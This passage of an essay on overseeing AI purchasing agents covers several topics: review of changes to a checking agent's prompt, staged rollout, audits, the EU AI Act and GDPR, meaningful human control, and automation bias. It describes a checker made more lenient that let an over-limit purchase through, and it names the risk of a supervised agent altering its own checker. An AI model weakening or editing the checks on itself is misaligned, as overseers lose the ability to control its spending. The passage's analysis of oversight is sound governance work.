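It also recommends matching the review to the risk, with a lighter review for minor changes such as prompt refinements. A lighter review could be a mistake when the prompt belongs to a model that checks other agents. In the $80 camera case, looser instructions for the checking agent helped let the higher limit through. Changing a few words in a checking agent's instructions can matter more than introducing a new version of the shopping agent, so those changes need a full review.

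Before such a change takes effect, the company should run the new checker on old transactions, including known bad ones, and compare its decisions with those of the current version. A person who did not write the change should review the differences and approve it. The supervised agent must not be able to make the change itself.

Introducing agents gradually limits the harm from anything the review misses. In October 2025, GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, gave two coding agents to its own employees only. It kept the agents away from critical systems and did not let them connect to outside tools. While employees used the agents, GovTech built central logging and tested its controls. It has since begun to extend access to developers at other agencies.

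Someone also has to check the checking system even when nothing has changed. Under the European Commission's payment rules, a bank that skips identity checks for low-risk payments needs an audit of its method, model and reported fraud rates at least once a year. An outside auditor must do the audit in the first year and at least every three years after that. A company that lets software approve its agents' transactions could reasonably adopt the same schedule.

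### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). The provider must enable them to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output and override it. They must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

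A signed mandate alone would not meet these duties, because it is signed before the system is used and Article 14 requires oversight during use. But the article does not generally require a person to approve each action. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The main exception is for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for some police and border uses.

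Most shopping agents probably fall outside the article. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields with high-risk systems. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every system in a listed field is high-risk. An agent that shortlists job applicants might be high-risk, but one that buys printer paper almost certainly would not be.

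These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is now 2 August 2028.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. It could apply when a lender's agent refuses someone a loan, but it normally would not apply to a camera order. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions made with the person's explicit consent, but in both cases the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. The article would probably still apply if an employee approved every refusal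 without reading it.

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22, which EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, describes as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft discussed by the member states left that change out.

Singapore's framework is guidance rather than law. MDDI's January announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), presents it as recommended measures for organisations. Its position is close to the one argued here, because it treats continuous human oversight of every agent as impractical at scale and recommends approval at significant points instead. It still holds organisations and the people who supervise their agents accountable for the agents' actions.

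### Meaningful human control

A company could do all these tasks and still face the objection that nobody controlled a particular purchase. The philosophical debate about this kind of control began with weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Some critics hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Others think a commander only needs to follow proper procedures when deciding to use the weapon.

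*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for control. It argues that a person's presence is not enough, since she may lack the information or options to influence what happens. It also does not require her to act close to the event in time or place.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts, so that if either had been different, its behaviour would have been too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with software that relied on snow to tell wolves from huskies in photographs, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, so even when its answer was correct, it was responding to the background instead of the animal.

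The list with the swapped digits has the same fault, since the verifiers tracked a product number and not the buyer's wish for a working camera. A mandate she cannot cancel also stops tracking her reasons once she no longer wants a camera. On this account, accurate limits and a working way to cancel give the buyer more control than approving purchases without reading them.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may justifiably hold her responsible. Her responsibility can come from an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would drive.

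People can still oversee an agent through mandates, which they sign before it makes a purchase. A buyer who signs a mandate can be responsible for a later purchase, provided she understood when she signed what the agent might do. But her signature alone does not show that she understood. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly criticize relying on military procedures, because a commander can follow every step and still misjudge what a weapon can do.

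Control can also fail when no one both understands the system's limits and accepts responsibility for its results. Programmers may know the limits but assume that users are responsible, while users may accept responsibility but overestimate the system. The $80 camera could be such a case, if the provider's engineers knew that the checking agent had become more lenient and left the decision to a user who thought the agent was still protecting her.

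To prevent this, a supervisor needs to check that an agent's limits and stop procedure work before she switches it on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar duty for pilots, who must establish in advance whether an aircraft will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot cannot inspect everything herself, so designers have a duty to make such checks feasible. An agent's provider could offer a test mode in which the owner places an order over her limit and watches the bank refuse it.

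Oversight of mandates can thus satisfy both conditions for the contact lenses or the capped data budget, where the limits cover most of what the principal cares about. It is much less likely to satisfy them for "buy whatever I need this month". What matters in the psychiatric notes depends on the contents of each page, and a mandate signed beforehand cannot account for pages that nobody has read.

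The account requires a system to respond to reasons well enough for its purpose, but people still have to decide how reliable an agent must be. Control also does not guarantee good conduct, since a principal can fully control an agent and use it to cheat her suppliers.

### Loss of attention and skill

A critic may reply that this oversight will weaken over time. A supervisor who watches an agent for months and sees nothing wrong has even less reason to stay alert than someone who approves transactions. A purchasing clerk who no longer places orders may also forget how to recognise a bad one, and so be of little help when the agent refers a decision to her.

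IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially after it has worked well for a long time. It also warns that agents often take over the entry-level tasks from which new employees learn. Even if an experienced clerk keeps her judgment for years, her successor may never acquire it. If the agent then becomes unavailable, the company may have nobody who can do the work by hand.

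The AI Act deals with part of the problem by requiring providers to help supervisors stay aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of this attempt to "de-bias" human oversight. Awareness alone is probably a weak remedy, because people can know about a bias and still be subject to it.

One reply to the critic is that per-transaction approval has the same weakness. Late in a session, the testers caught about 5% of dangerous commands. Requiring approval for each transaction would not keep people attentive, and clicking a button to approve purchases teaches a new employee very little about purchasing. This reply answers the critic on which of the two systems to choose, but it does not make the remaining supervisors any better.

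A more useful approach is to avoid giving people tasks that require constant watching, since their concentration lapses. Code can continuously compare a total with a limit and pause the agent until a person arrives. That person then has a specific question to answer about a transaction that has already stopped. Audits also last a limited time, and planted faults can test whether the auditor is still checking carefully.

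People need to practice on real work to keep their skills. IMDA recommends identifying the core abilities of each job and giving people enough training and experience to keep them. A company might have its clerks place one order in 20 themselves. If an order takes ten minutes at $30 an hour, this costs $5 for every 20 orders, or 25 cents an order. A company can afford that when it buys office furniture, but not when it buys data at one cent a purchase, since the practice would cost 25 times as much as the data and preserve no skill worth keeping.

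An occasional exercise may not be enough for the $40,000 part. An engineer learns to read specifications by reading many of them and discovering which mistakes matter when a part fails to fit. If the agent does all the routine comparisons, the company will have to give some of that work back to junior engineers, even though they will be slower than the agent.
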